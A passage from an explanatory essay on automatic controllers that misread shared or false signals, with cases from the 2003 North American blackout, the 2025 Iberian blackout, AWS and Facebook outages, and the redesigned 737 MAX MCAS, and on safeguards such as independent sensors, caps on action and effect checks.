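Suppose that one high reading in 100 comes from a faulty sensor and the rest are real. Suppose also that a full command ends a real one nine times in ten, but never ends a false one. Of 99 real events, about 10 remain after one command, 1 after two and 0.1 after three. The single false one is still there each time. The probability that the sensor is at fault therefore rises from 1% to 9% after one command that fails to end the reading, to 50% after two and to 91% after three. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each command has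 the same chance of working.)

The pilots' corrections complicate the test. If a pilot trims the nose back up during a real approach to a stall, the angle of attack stays high because of the pilot, and the software needs to repeat the nose-down command. This is a fair reason to allow a second attempt, but a much weaker reason to allow a tenth, because by then the crew has either made the same mistake nine times or has information that the software lacks.

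Waiting for the result also takes time, which an aircraft close to the ground may not have. With the figures above, a function that stopped after one command would fail in one of every 10 real events, and one that stopped after two would fail in one of every 100. But if each command can move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, the second may leave the pilots without enough control to recover.

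## When many controllers misread one shared failure

MCAS and the MD-81's thrust function were each a single controller acting on one aircraft. A power grid or a cloud-computing service has thousands of controllers, and most of them measure only one line, transformer or server. Their designers expect local faults, such as a tree touching a line or a disk failing. A sensible response to a local fault is to switch off the faulty part and shift its work to neighbouring parts.

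When a problem affects the whole system, each controller detects it locally and responds as if it were local. One response usually does little harm, because operators run a power grid so that it can lose any single line. But every part that switches off shifts load onto the rest and brings the next controller closer to its limit. The harm depends on the combined effect of these responses, which no local controller measures.

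### Power lines without a short circuit

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an estimated 50 million people in the US Midwest and Northeast and in Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It began in Ohio, where three high-voltage lines sagged into trees between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m. Relays correctly disconnected them, because each had a short circuit. The current moved to other lines and the voltage in the area fell. Operators at the local utility, FirstEnergy, didn't see the danger because their alarm software had failed. At 4:05:57 p.m. a relay disconnected another major line, Sammis–Star, even though it had no short circuit.

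The relay on that line was a distance relay, which looks for short circuits by dividing the voltage by the current:

apparent impedance = voltage / current

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio of voltage to current is small. The ratio also grows with the length of wire between the relay and the fault, so engineers can use it to measure distance. If the fault is on the relay's own line, the relay disconnects the line at once. If the fault seems to be further away, on the next line, the relay waits, typically for a second or more, to let a closer relay act first. Engineers call the longest backup range zone 3, and it is useful when the closer relay is broken.

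Heavy load and low voltage also make the result small. Suppose four parallel lines share 6,000 amps at 200 kilovolts, and each relay trips if its reading stays below 90 ohms. (The numbers are invented.)

| Lines in service | Current in each | Voltage | Apparent impedance | Relay's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,500 amps | 200 kV | 133 ohms | None |
| 3 | 2,000 amps | 190 kV | 95 ohms | None |
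| 2 | 3,000 amps | 180 kV | 60 ohms | Disconnects the line |

Trees disable the first two lines, and the relays then disconnect the other two, although nothing is touching them. A real relay also uses the timing between voltage and current, which differs between a short circuit and ordinary load. That helps tell them apart, but a zone that reaches far enough to back up a distant relay can still include some very heavy loads.

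The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) identifies the loss of the Sammis–Star line as the point where the cascade became uncontrollable. Long-range relays then disconnected more overloaded lines across Ohio and Michigan, too quickly for operators to intervene. More than 500 generating units shut down within about seven minutes.

The relays may only have hastened some of these losses, because an overloaded line heats up, sags and may hit a tree anyway. But lines can usually carry an overload for some minutes, and that time could have mattered. The task force's modelling suggests that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped would have averted the blackout. The misreading probably added greatly to the harm at Sammis–Star. It mattered less for lines that tripped late in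 the cascade, when the power flows were already swinging violently. North American rules now require relays on important lines to tolerate 150% of the line's rated current, even when the voltage has dropped to 85% of normal.

### Transformers that bring the demand back

Low voltage gives a struggling grid some relief without anyone intervening, because many appliances draw less power. An electric heater at 90% of its normal voltage draws only 81% of its normal power, since its power is proportional to the square of the voltage.

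Tap changers remove that relief. A transformer's output voltage depends on the ratio of the turns in its two coils, and a tap changer adjusts the ratio in small steps to keep the customers' voltage near a setpoint. It usually waits tens of seconds before acting. The correction works well when the voltage is low because of conditions in one district. But when the whole region's supply lines are overloaded, raising the voltage brings back the customers' demand, and the lines have to carry more current. That lowers the voltage at every other transformer on the same lines, so their tap changers act too.

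Suppose three lines supply a region of many equal districts, and heavy demand has pulled the voltage at the far end down to 89% of its value at the power stations. The setpoint is 95%. In this simplified model, customers' equipment behaves like plain heaters, and all the transformers move together.

| Situation | Boost from the transformers | Voltage on the lines | Customers' voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
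| Three lines, tap changers yet to act | 0% | 89% | 89% |
| Three lines, after they act | 12% | 85% | 95% |
| One line lost | 12% | 73% | 82% |
| Two lines, after more steps | 25% | 65% | 81% |

If only one district in ten corrected its voltage, it would need a boost of about 6.5%. When every district does so, each needs 12%, because each correction lowers the supply voltage for the others. Customers are satisfied at that stage, and the only sign of trouble is the lower voltage on the lines.

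The last step is the dangerous one because, after the region loses a line, more boost barely raises the customers' voltage, and beyond a certain point lowers it. Past that point, the extra current in the lines lowers the voltage more than the extra turns raise it. The loop has reversed, like the gas valve that lowered its own pressure reading, and the tap changers keep stepping upwards because the customers' voltage is still below 95%. Meanwhile, the low voltage and high current on the lines bring the distance relays closer to tripping.

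Real tap changers often have a range of only about 10% in each direction, so they may hit their limit before they reach the last row. Grid operators can also block them when the voltage on the high-voltage side is low. That voltage shows whether a shortage is regional or local, which the customers' voltage can't show.

### Too much voltage in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025 continental Spain and Portugal lost all power because the voltage was too high. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the final report by an expert panel of the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E), calls it the first event of its kind in Europe.

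The cascade depended on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing any net work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. Long, lightly loaded lines supply it. Spain's large wind and solar plants mostly absorbed it, but in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was, so they absorbed less when their output fell. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates that a drop in output of about 500 megawatts in the minute before the first large disconnection reduced the absorption of reactive power by about 100 megavars.

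In the previous half hour, operators had calmed oscillations in the grid by connecting more lines and cutting exports, which also raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had pulled the voltage down. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) records that about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators switched the reactors by hand and had no time to connect the rest.

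At 12:32:57, protection equipment near Granada disconnected plants that were supplying 355 megawatts and absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. The voltage on the transmission grid rose from just under 418 kilovolts to 424, according to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). Nineteen seconds later, plants near Badajoz supplying 727 megawatts disconnected, and within about another second, plants supplying 928 megawatts disconnected in five provinces. Each disconnection reduced the amount of reactive power being absorbed, which raised the voltage for the plants still connected.

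The first plants disconnected while the grid's voltage was still within Spain's 435-kilovolt limit for normal operation. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, infers that tap changers were partly to blame. They had been compensating for low voltage and may have adjusted too slowly when it rose, leaving the voltage inside the plants too high. Red Eléctrica had an interest in blaming other companies' plants, but ENTSO-E's panel also found that many protection settings didn't meet the requirements or didn't suit the grid's needs.

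Some of these disconnections followed a correct diagnosis. Where the voltage inside a plant really threatened its equipment, the relay responded to a real danger, and the harm came from a side effect, as at the Moerdijk chemical plant. A relay set to trip at a voltage the plant could safely withstand mistook a tolerable rise for a dangerous one. In both cases, the plant's protection made the shared problem worse.

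The loss of so much generation also made the grid's frequency fall, which triggered a second automatic response, load shedding. It disconnects blocks of demand on the assumption that a falling frequency means the grid has too little generation. According to Red Eléctrica, it cut off about 2,600 megawatts of pumps, then large industrial customers and parts of the distribution network. Spain was short of generation, but disconnecting demand also takes load off the lines, which raises the voltage.

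The official accounts differ on how much this effect mattered. Red Eléctrica says load shedding spread the voltage problem to the northern half of the country. The Spanish government's inquiry found only that it may have contributed to the surge, as Latief (2025) reports in *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. In its chart of causes, the panel includes a further loss of reactive absorption by both load and generators, and it says in its slides that load shedding was "unable to stop the blackout due to its overvoltage nature". Albustami and Taha, drawing on the full final report, list the disconnection of load and pumps among the things that raised the voltage in the final minute.

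The evidence therefore shows that the generators' disconnections drove the voltage up. Load shedding very probably raised it further, but the grid would probably have collapsed without it. The shedding came after the main losses of generation, according to the extract from the panel's report in the Spanish blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), and the grid collapsed about five seconds after losing step with the rest of Europe. Without load shedding, the frequency would have fallen faster. The panel wants load-shedding plans to take account of fast voltage changes as well as frequency.

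### Lost contact, lost copies

The storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had a similar cascade in April 2011. The service keeps copies of each customer's data on different servers. If a server loses contact with the server that holds the second copy of its data, the software treats that copy as lost and looks for free space to make a new one. This is the right response to a broken server, since another failure could destroy the only remaining copy.

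AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011) describes a network failure at a site in Virginia. During routine work, engineers moved traffic onto a backup network that was far too small for it. Many servers lost contact at the same moment with the partners that held copies of their data. The copies still existed, but when the engineers restored the network, all those servers began searching for space to make new ones.

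They soon used up the free space. Servers that found none kept searching, and AWS later concluded that the software had not slowed its retries enough. About 13% of the storage volumes in that part of the service became stuck. Requests to create new volumes also piled up and tied up the central control servers, a problem that BYU's *Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption in the US East Region* describes as thread starvation. This spread the trouble to customers whose data was in healthy parts of the region. Engineers had to disconnect the affected servers from the control system, stop the searches and add hardware.

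Each server could detect only its own lost connection, not how many others had been lost. Suppose there are 10,000 servers and each breaks down about once in three years. About nine would then break down on an average day, and it would be extraordinary for hundreds to do so within one minute. An observer who could see all the lost connections would therefore immediately suspect the network. But for a server that detects only its own lost connection, the most likely explanation may well be that its partner has broken down.

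AWS responded by keeping more spare capacity for such events, making servers wait longer between attempts, and having them try to reconnect to their old partners before looking for new ones. The last change addresses the misdiagnosis itself, because a server that can reconnect to its old partner no longer treats it as lost.

### Name servers that withdrew

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 started when a mistaken maintenance command disconnected the company's data centres from one another and from the internet. Facebook described the sequence the next day. The company ran name servers, which translate a name such as facebook.com into a network address, at many smaller sites around the world. A name server that could not reach the data centres was designed to withdraw the announcements that tell the rest of the internet how to find it.

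That rule works well if one site has a bad connection, because users' requests then go to another site. This time none of the sites could reach the data centres. Each site withdrew as if only its own connection had failed, so nobody could find the name servers, even though they were still running.

The sites would have been down even without the withdrawal, since the data centres behind them were unreachable. The withdrawal mainly slowed the repair. It disabled internal tools that the engineers would normally have used to find the fault, and the company had to send people to the data centres in person. Recovery took about six hours. The outage lasted longer than it would have if the automation had done nothing, though it is unclear by how much.

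While Facebook's name servers were missing, apps and people kept looking up its address after getting no answer. The Stack reported that the volume of look-ups burdened public name servers run by other companies.

### An overload that outlasts its cause

A program that receives no answer to a request can't tell whether a message was lost or the server is overloaded. Sending the request again helps if a message was lost, but it makes an overload worse, which can lead to more retries. Nathan Bronson and colleagues developed a general theory of such loops in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A metastable failure keeps itself going after the event that triggered it has ended.

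Take a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. Each program waits one second for an answer and then tries again, up to three times. Now the server freezes for five seconds. New requests keep arriving at 800 a second, and the retries join them:

| Second of the freeze | New requests | Retries | Total arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| 2 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
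| 3 | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 800 | 2,400 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 800 | 2,400 | 3,200 |

When the server starts working again, 11,200 requests are waiting. The server handles 1,000 a second, so a request that joins the back of the queue waits more than 11 seconds, by which time its sender has given up. New requests also time out, so each is sent four times, and requests keep arriving at 3,200 a second. The queue now grows by 2,200 a second. The server is healthy and fully busy, but all its answers come too late.

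Without retries, 4,000 requests would have been waiting after the freeze. The server could handle 200 more requests a second than it normally received, so it would have cleared the queue in 20 seconds.

The overload lasts because the server accepts requests and finishes them after the senders have stopped waiting. If it could reject excess requests instantly and without using any capacity, it would give a useful answer to 1,000 requests a second. Users want only 800, so the retries would soon die out.

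The overload persists even though demand has stayed normal throughout. The queue shrinks only when fewer than 1,000 requests, including retries, arrive each second. If each new request is attempted four times, that means fewer than 250 new requests a second, less than a third of the usual number. Between 250 and 1,000 new requests a second, the service can be either healthy or stuck at the same level of demand, depending on what has happened to it recently. Bronson and colleagues call a healthy system in this range "vulnerable". Companies deliberately run their services there because staying below 250 would leave at least three-quarters of the hardware idle.

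Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched public incident reports for such failures. They found 22 at 11 organisations, and attributed at least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to this kind of failure. Retries helped sustain more than half of the cases. Companies choose which incidents to report and mostly report serious ones, so the study shows that the pattern recurs in large outages but not how often it occurs overall. Some of the failures involve no misdiagnosis. For example, a service that loses its cache, a store of recent answers, may become too slow to refill it.

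Brooker (2021) welcomed the theory but thought its novelty was overstated, since such problems were already well known in control engineering, health care and operations research. The gas valve with the reversed loop supports that view. Bronson and colleagues left open how to protect a system against loops that nobody has yet identified. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulators and test services to predict the conditions that make a simple service vulnerable.

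### Health checks that removed working servers

AWS had another large outage in Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025. It involved both a self-sustaining overload and a misdiagnosis by many automatic checks. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* divides the outage into three periods. The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, when a software fault deleted the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Customers could use the database again by 2:40 a.m.

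The overload came next, in the AWS system that manages the physical machines running customers' virtual servers. This system must regularly renew a record, called a lease, for each machine. It needed DynamoDB to do so, and many leases had expired during the outage. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all at once, and there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the servers that the management system ran on. The leases were back by 5:28, nearly three hours after the original fault had ended.

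New virtual servers could then start, but the system that sets up their network connections had its own backlog. Some of these servers were load balancers, which spread customers' requests over many machines. An automatic health-check system tests whether each load balancer and the machines behind it are working, and removes those that fail. At 5:30 a.m., new servers whose connections were not ready began to fail these checks, even where the load balancer and the machines behind it were healthy. The health-check system removed them, restored them when a later check succeeded, and removed them again.

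All this switching increased the load on the health-check system, so its results arrived late. These delays triggered a stronger response, and the system stopped sending traffic to a load balancer's servers in an entire zone (one of the region's separate groups of data centres). The remaining servers then had to handle that traffic as well.

At 9:36 a.m., while the underlying network trouble was still going on, engineers turned off the automatic removal and brought the healthy servers back, which ended the connection errors. In most accidents, investigators can only estimate what would have happened without the automation, but here the engineers could observe it. They turned the automatic removal on again at 2:09 p.m.

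The checks were needed because a load balancer that kept sending requests to dead machines would fail many customers. But removing a server helps only if others can take over its work, which depends on how many the system has already removed. AWS decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks make it abandon a zone, according to InfoQ (2025). The limit works even without a correct diagnosis, because the system can still remove a few dead servers, and if the checks are wrong, most of the working servers stay in use.

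## Independent checks and limits on what the controller may do

Most of the accidents described so far lacked a safeguard like AWS's new limit on removing servers, or had one that failed along with the controller. The table compares twelve of these accidents. A "source" may be a sensor, a power supply or a software estimate. A dash means that the feature was absent or that the evidence doesn't establish it.

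| Accident | Relied on one source | Backup used the same source | False signal looked valid | Could do serious harm unaided | No limit on repetition | No test of effect | Stronger fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| SAS 751, 1991 | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| SOHO, 1998 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Sammis–Star relay, 2003 | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
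| DART, 2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Taum Sauk, 2005 | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Learjet 60, 2008 | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Hitomi, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Merrimack Valley, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Cruise, 2023 | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
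| AWS health checks, 2025 | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement. A more serious weakness is that the table includes only cases that ended badly, so it can't show how often a feature causes harm. Ten of the twelve controllers relied on one source, but if nine in ten controllers that never had an accident do too, those ten cases are no evidence against the practice. Most home thermostats, for example, have one sensor and cause no trouble. Authority to do serious harm appears in every row partly because a controller without it would not have caused an accident serious enough to investigate. The table is more useful for finding which safeguard might have interrupted each accident. It is almost no help for Cruise, because the fault there was missing from the software's list.

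### Mistakes made before the system starts

*Out of control* (2003), a booklet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), examines 34 incidents involving industrial control systems, using an analysis that dates from 1995. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists their primary causes. Inadequate specification, meaning a poor statement of what the system had to do, accounted for 44%. Changes after the system entered service caused 20%, design and implementation 15%, operation and maintenance 15%, and installation and commissioning 6%.

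Those percentages correspond to only 15, 7, 5, 5 and 2 incidents. HSE chose cases to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, so its sample has a selection problem too. Still, the Learjet and Lawrence accidents fit the two largest categories. The Learjet's rule for recognising that it was on the ground did not cover an abandoned take-off, which is a fault of specification. The gas regulators in Lawrence measured the right main until the company changed the network around them.

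A specification can be wrong even when the instrument works. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, in *What Went Wrong?*, describes a firefighting water supply with a low-pressure alarm. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but the pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm silent. The alarm detected low pressure, although its designers had wanted it to detect a lack of available water.

A larger French study, the Ministry of Ecology, Sustainable Development and Energy's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* (2015), also includes accidents that happened for lack of automation. It covers 325 accidents up to 2012 that involved the processing part of automated systems, including the people supervising them. Among the cases with a failure of this kind, 80% involved ordinary control functions and 25% involved safety functions, with some overlap. In 50 of the 325 accidents, the problem was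 missing or incomplete automation. At a refinery on the Loire in 2008, for example, a leaking pipe without remote monitoring spilled 478 tonnes of fuel oil over five hours. The ministry warns that some industries report accidents more fully than others, so these figures are also a rough guide. They still suggest that a safeguard that switches automation off needs as much justification as one that leaves it on.

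### Two sensors and a shared cause

The most direct remedy for a false reading is a second sensor. If the two disagree by more than a set amount, the controller can stop acting and alert someone. With three sensors, it can use the middle value, so one badly wrong reading has little effect.

The benefit depends on how often the sensors fail together. Suppose each one gives a false reading on one day in 100 (p = 0.01), and that a share β of those failures has a cause that affects both sensors. This is the beta factor from the gas regulators. The chance that both are wrong on a given day is then

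both wrong = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

The first term covers failures that share a cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues estimated β by reviewing about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations and sorting the failures by whether they shared a cause. They suggest a β of 15% for sensors that measure pressure, level, temperature and flow, compared with 6% in a 2013 industry handbook.

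| Share of failures with a common cause | Both sensors wrong | Improvement over one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day in 10,000 | 100 times |
| 6% | 1 day in about 1,450 | 15 times |
| 15% | 1 day in about 640 | 6 times |

Better sensors don't restore the lost benefit. If β, the share of a sensor's failures that also affect the other sensor, stays at 15%, adding a second sensor can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of 6.7 (1 divided by 0.15), however rarely each one fails. Comparing the readings catches most cases where both sensors fail separately, because they will seldom give the same wrong reading. It misses shared failures like the one at Taum Sauk, where three sensors in one loose pipe gave matching wrong readings.

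The 15% is an average across installations that varied widely. For certain equipment, Hauge and colleagues found no common-cause failures on some installations and an excessive share on others. PDS Forum's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) has since updated the industry's values.

Standing down also has a drawback. In the 15% example, exactly one of the two sensors is wrong on about 1.7% of days, so the function is unavailable more often than a single sensor would have been wrong. This is worthwhile if the system can manage without the function for a while, but a satellite that stopped controlling its orientation would eventually lose power.

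### Protection that does not use the controller's sensors

Chemical plants and refineries commonly have two automatic systems. One runs the process from minute to minute, and the other acts only when a measurement passes a danger limit, shutting a valve or stopping a pump. Under the international standard IEC 61511, engineers should normally keep the second, called a safety instrumented system, separate from the first.

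The standard's guidance, IEC (2003), explains why, using the example of a tank whose level sensor serves both the controller and the protection system. If the sensor fails and reads low, the controller opens the valve to refill a tank that is already full. The protection system should stop the overflow, but it reads the same sensor, so the fault that causes the overflow also prevents the system from detecting it. The same thing happened with the second gas regulator in Lawrence, DART's collision-avoidance software and Hitomi's fault detection.

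A separate sensor is only part of the remedy. According to IEC, engineers generally also separate the two systems' valves or other final devices, decision-making computers, and wiring. IEC warns that sensors from different manufacturers add little if they connect to the process in the same way, since the same dirt can plug both connections. It advises placing the measuring points as far apart as accuracy and response time allow. In Lawrence, both sensing lines ended in the same main.

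Power supplies need the same attention. HSE's *Control systems* counts everything a safety function requires, including utilities, as part of the safety system. Under that rule, the electrical supply for Rancho Seco's auxiliary feedwater instruments would have belonged on the diagram.

Engineers can't simply multiply the risk reductions of two protection systems, because the same cause can make both fail. In an IEC example, a system with redundant sensors and valves reduces a risk by a factor of about 3,300. Two such systems would reduce it by a factor of more than 10 million if they failed independently, but they share a specification, programmers, maintenance staff and weather. A more practical second system may be a single switch, a relay and a valve. It provides only about a 130-fold reduction by itself, but it shares far less with the first. Together, the two would in theory provide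 about a 430,000-fold reduction, though that figure is still somewhat too optimistic.

According to the Ministry of Ecology, Sustainable Development and Energy, an electrical fault at an ammonia plant in France in 1997 sent a false signal that a compressor had stopped. In response, the automation closed the valve that drained liquid ammonia from a vessel. The vessel filled, and liquid escaped through a device meant to release only gas, poisoning workers nearby. After the accident, the plant replaced the faulty arrangement with a safety mechanism independent of the process controller.

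Separation costs money, and every extra part needs testing. Different technologies also give maintenance staff more ways to make mistakes, which is why IEC accepts identical equipment for many applications. Manufacturers have also brought the two systems closer together. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) describes designs ranging from unconnected equipment to a single controller running both functions. Combined controllers were still rare, but systems that shared a network or engineering workstation were becoming more common. The association, an industry group, considers such designs workable with extra precautions. One of its concerns is that the same people may design, modify and maintain both systems, and so make the same mistake in both.

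A new edition of the guidance quoted here came out in 2016, and IEC (2026) still sells it. IEC is close to publishing a revision of the more general standard, IEC 61508-2, that adds requirements on common-cause failures.

A protection system can respond to a level that is too high without identifying the cause. This is its main advantage over more sophisticated diagnosis. It is also a limitation, because the response can do harm through side effects that the designers missed, as the closed outlet did at Moerdijk.

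### Caps on size, rate and number

Engineers can also limit what the controller can do. In the simplified gas system, where a half-open valve gives a pressure of 0.5, suppose a mechanical stop keeps the valve from opening beyond 0.7. If the sensor fails, the pressure rises to 0.7, 40% too high, instead of doubling. But on a freezing evening customers may need the valve open to 0.8, and the stop would then leave them short of gas even though nothing has failed.

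A cap on speed slows the movement but doesn't change the final position. At a tenth of its usual speed, the valve with the dead sensor takes 100 seconds to open fully instead of 10. The delay is useful only if something else can detect and stop the error in that time, and the cap also slows every genuine correction.

A cap on the number of actions limits how far a controller can go by repeating small steps. If the valve must stop after two steps of 0.1, it also ends at 0.7. The weak point is the rule that resets the count. If any brief change in the reading starts a new count, the controller can take any number of steps, two at a time.

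Caps reduce the consequences of a misdiagnosis without changing its probability. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) separates these effects by multiplying three terms: the probability of a failure, the probability that it leads to harm, and the severity of the harm. Its example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. The cause was a configuration error rather than a misdiagnosis, but the same arithmetic applies. If the losses had built up evenly, a cap that halted trading after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million. The firm would have needed to set the cap high enough to avoid interrupting trading on a busy but normal day.

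### The redesigned MCAS

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare sensor readings and added several limits on what it could do. The original function relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, activated again after the pilot used the trim switch, and moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its current position. The FAA identifies a change that addresses each of these faults.

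The flight computers now read both sensors and shut MCAS off for the rest of the flight if the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time. On Lion Air 610 the difference was about 21 degrees, so this change addresses the false reading that started the sequence. Boeing couldn't set the limit much lower, because the sensors have manufacturing tolerances and the air flows a little differently past the two sides of the fuselage.

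A smaller error can still pass, so the computers use the middle value of the two current readings and the previous result. Suppose one sensor reads 5 degrees too high. While both readings rise, the middle value is the lower, correct reading, so the faulty sensor doesn't make MCAS act early. While both fall, the middle value is the higher, faulty reading, so MCAS may take longer to detect that the event is over.

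Switching MCAS off is acceptable because the aircraft can fly without it. The control column then feels lighter than the rules allow in a few unusual manoeuvres, but in tests the aircraft's basic stall behaviour complied with the rules whether MCAS was on or off.

The second change limits repetition. MCAS may activate once when the angle of attack rises past the threshold, and it can't activate again until the angle has fallen well below it. Pressing the pilot's switch now pauses the command instead of resetting MCAS, which may continue afterwards if the angle is still high and increasing. However often the pilot interrupts it, the total can't exceed one full command, at most 2.5 degrees. This addresses the repeated activation on Lion Air 610, where MCAS issued 26 or more commands, while still letting it complete a command in a real approach to a stall.

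A reading that kept crossing the threshold could still activate MCAS repeatedly, so Boeing also limited how far the system can move the stabiliser in total. The computers compare the stabiliser's position with its position at the first activation, and if the difference reaches a set value, they disable MCAS for the rest of the flight. At that limit, the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone. The limit is meant to prevent the kind of accumulated trim that had the first officer pulling with 93 pounds of force. The FAA doesn't expect it to come into use, given the other two changes, and describes it as an additional level of safety.

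The comparison is lost if the aircraft detects an electrical failure in one sensor's circuit, because it then discards that sensor and lets MCAS continue using the other alone. FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. That is reasonable for independent failures, but the sensors in Hauge's records show that failures are not always independent. Even if the remaining sensor did fail, its false reading could produce only one MCAS command.

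The FAA also asked a board of experts who had played no part in the original certification to examine the redesign. FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) found it safe for a return to service. Simulator tests also showed that a fault inside a flight computer could move the stabiliser wrongly even if both sensors were sound, which the new sensor comparison alone might not have prevented. Boeing responded with a monitor in which each flight computer calculates the trim command for itself and can block the other's if they disagree.

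### Checking the effect, and starting small

The new MCAS stops after one command whether or not the command has worked. A gas regulator can't do that, because it has to go on adjusting the pressure all day. What it could do is compare each change in the reading with the change it should have produced:

response ratio = actual change in the reading / predicted change

In the simplified gas system, opening the valve by 0.1 should raise the reading by 0.1, so the ratio is 1 when everything works. With a dead sensor it is 0. If the loop is reversed, it is negative. A controller that stopped whenever the ratio stayed near or below 0 would catch many of the failures described so far:

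| Case | Response ratio | Would the test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Merrimack Valley: valves open, but the abandoned main stays empty | About 0 | Yes |
| SOHO: thrusters fire, but the stopped gyroscope reads zero | 0 | Yes |
| Hitomi: braking commands speed up the spin | Negative | Yes |
| Tap changers on an overloaded grid | Small, then negative | Yes, perhaps late |
| Taum Sauk: sensors sit too high but still follow the water | About 1 | No |
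| Lion Air 610: sensor reads 21 degrees too high but still follows the nose | About 1 | No |

The test misses steady errors like the last two, so it can't replace an independent sensor.

The test can also raise false alarms. If customers light their stoves just as the valve opens, the extra demand may cancel the expected rise, and the ratio is 0 although nothing is wrong. A regulator that stopped then would cut the pressure on the evening when people most need gas. The controller should therefore require several poor results before it stops, which means allowing a few harmful actions first.

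Those early actions can be small. Before opening the valve from 0.5 to 1, the controller could open it to 0.52 and look for a rise of 0.02. If the reading normally varies by about 0.01, averaging four separate readings halves that to about 0.005, so the expected rise stands out. Hitomi's software could in principle have fired a short thruster pulse in each direction before a full manoeuvre. A pulse with the wrong sign would probably have shown up while the satellite was still turning slowly.

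Process plants already use small movements to check their equipment. IEC mentions partial-stroke testing, in which a plant regularly moves a shutdown valve partway to check that it isn't stuck, without stopping production. The test doesn't show whether closing the valve would be the right response to a given alarm.

A controller can't always test an action on a small scale first. A relay either disconnects a power line or leaves it connected. If a person is under a car, moving it even a few inches as a test may injure them. A small test can also mislead when the response isn't proportional to the action. For instance, a small increase in gas flow might all escape through a large leak, even though a larger increase would restore the pressure.

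### Halting when too much looks broken

A controller that manages many parts can also use the number that seem to have failed at once as evidence. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across groups of computers, does this. When a computer stops reporting that it is ready, Kubernetes normally evicts its programs so that they can run elsewhere. But after a network failure, moving the programs from every computer that stopped reporting could overload the rest, as the search for new copies did at AWS in 2011.

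Kubernetes therefore counts the computers in each zone that have stopped reporting. According to pkg.go.dev, a library of software documentation, the controller treats a zone as disrupted when the share of computers that aren't ready reaches a threshold. It then evicts programs more slowly in a large cluster and stops evicting them in a small one. AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* gives the threshold as 55%. In a small cluster with 40 computers in one zone, evictions would stop once 22 of them were no longer reporting.

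The rule doesn't identify the cause, and it can be wrong in both directions. If a network fault cuts off 20 of the 40 computers, that is just below the threshold, and Kubernetes keeps evicting programs at its normal rate. If a fire destroys 25 of them, the rule leaves their programs assigned to computers that no longer exist.

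## Waiting longer, or handing over to a person

When Kubernetes stops evicting programs, it is in effect waiting for better information or for a person to step in. Engineers often propose both remedies for automation that acts on false alarms. Each has worked in some systems and contributed to deaths in others, depending largely on how much time was available.

### Waiting before a shock

The best evidence for waiting comes from medicine. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a device for people at risk of sudden death from an abnormal heart rhythm. It monitors the heartbeat and treats dangerous rhythms with a burst of rapid pacing pulses or a strong shock. These rhythms arise in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, which may beat too fast to fill properly or quiver instead of beating.

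According to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, the device first checks whether the heart rate has stayed above a programmed limit for a programmed time before it treats a patient. Less dangerous rhythms can also meet this condition. Some start above the ventricles and make them beat fast without being deadly, and some fast ventricular rhythms stop by themselves within seconds. A device that treats these rhythms has misdiagnosed them or acted too soon.

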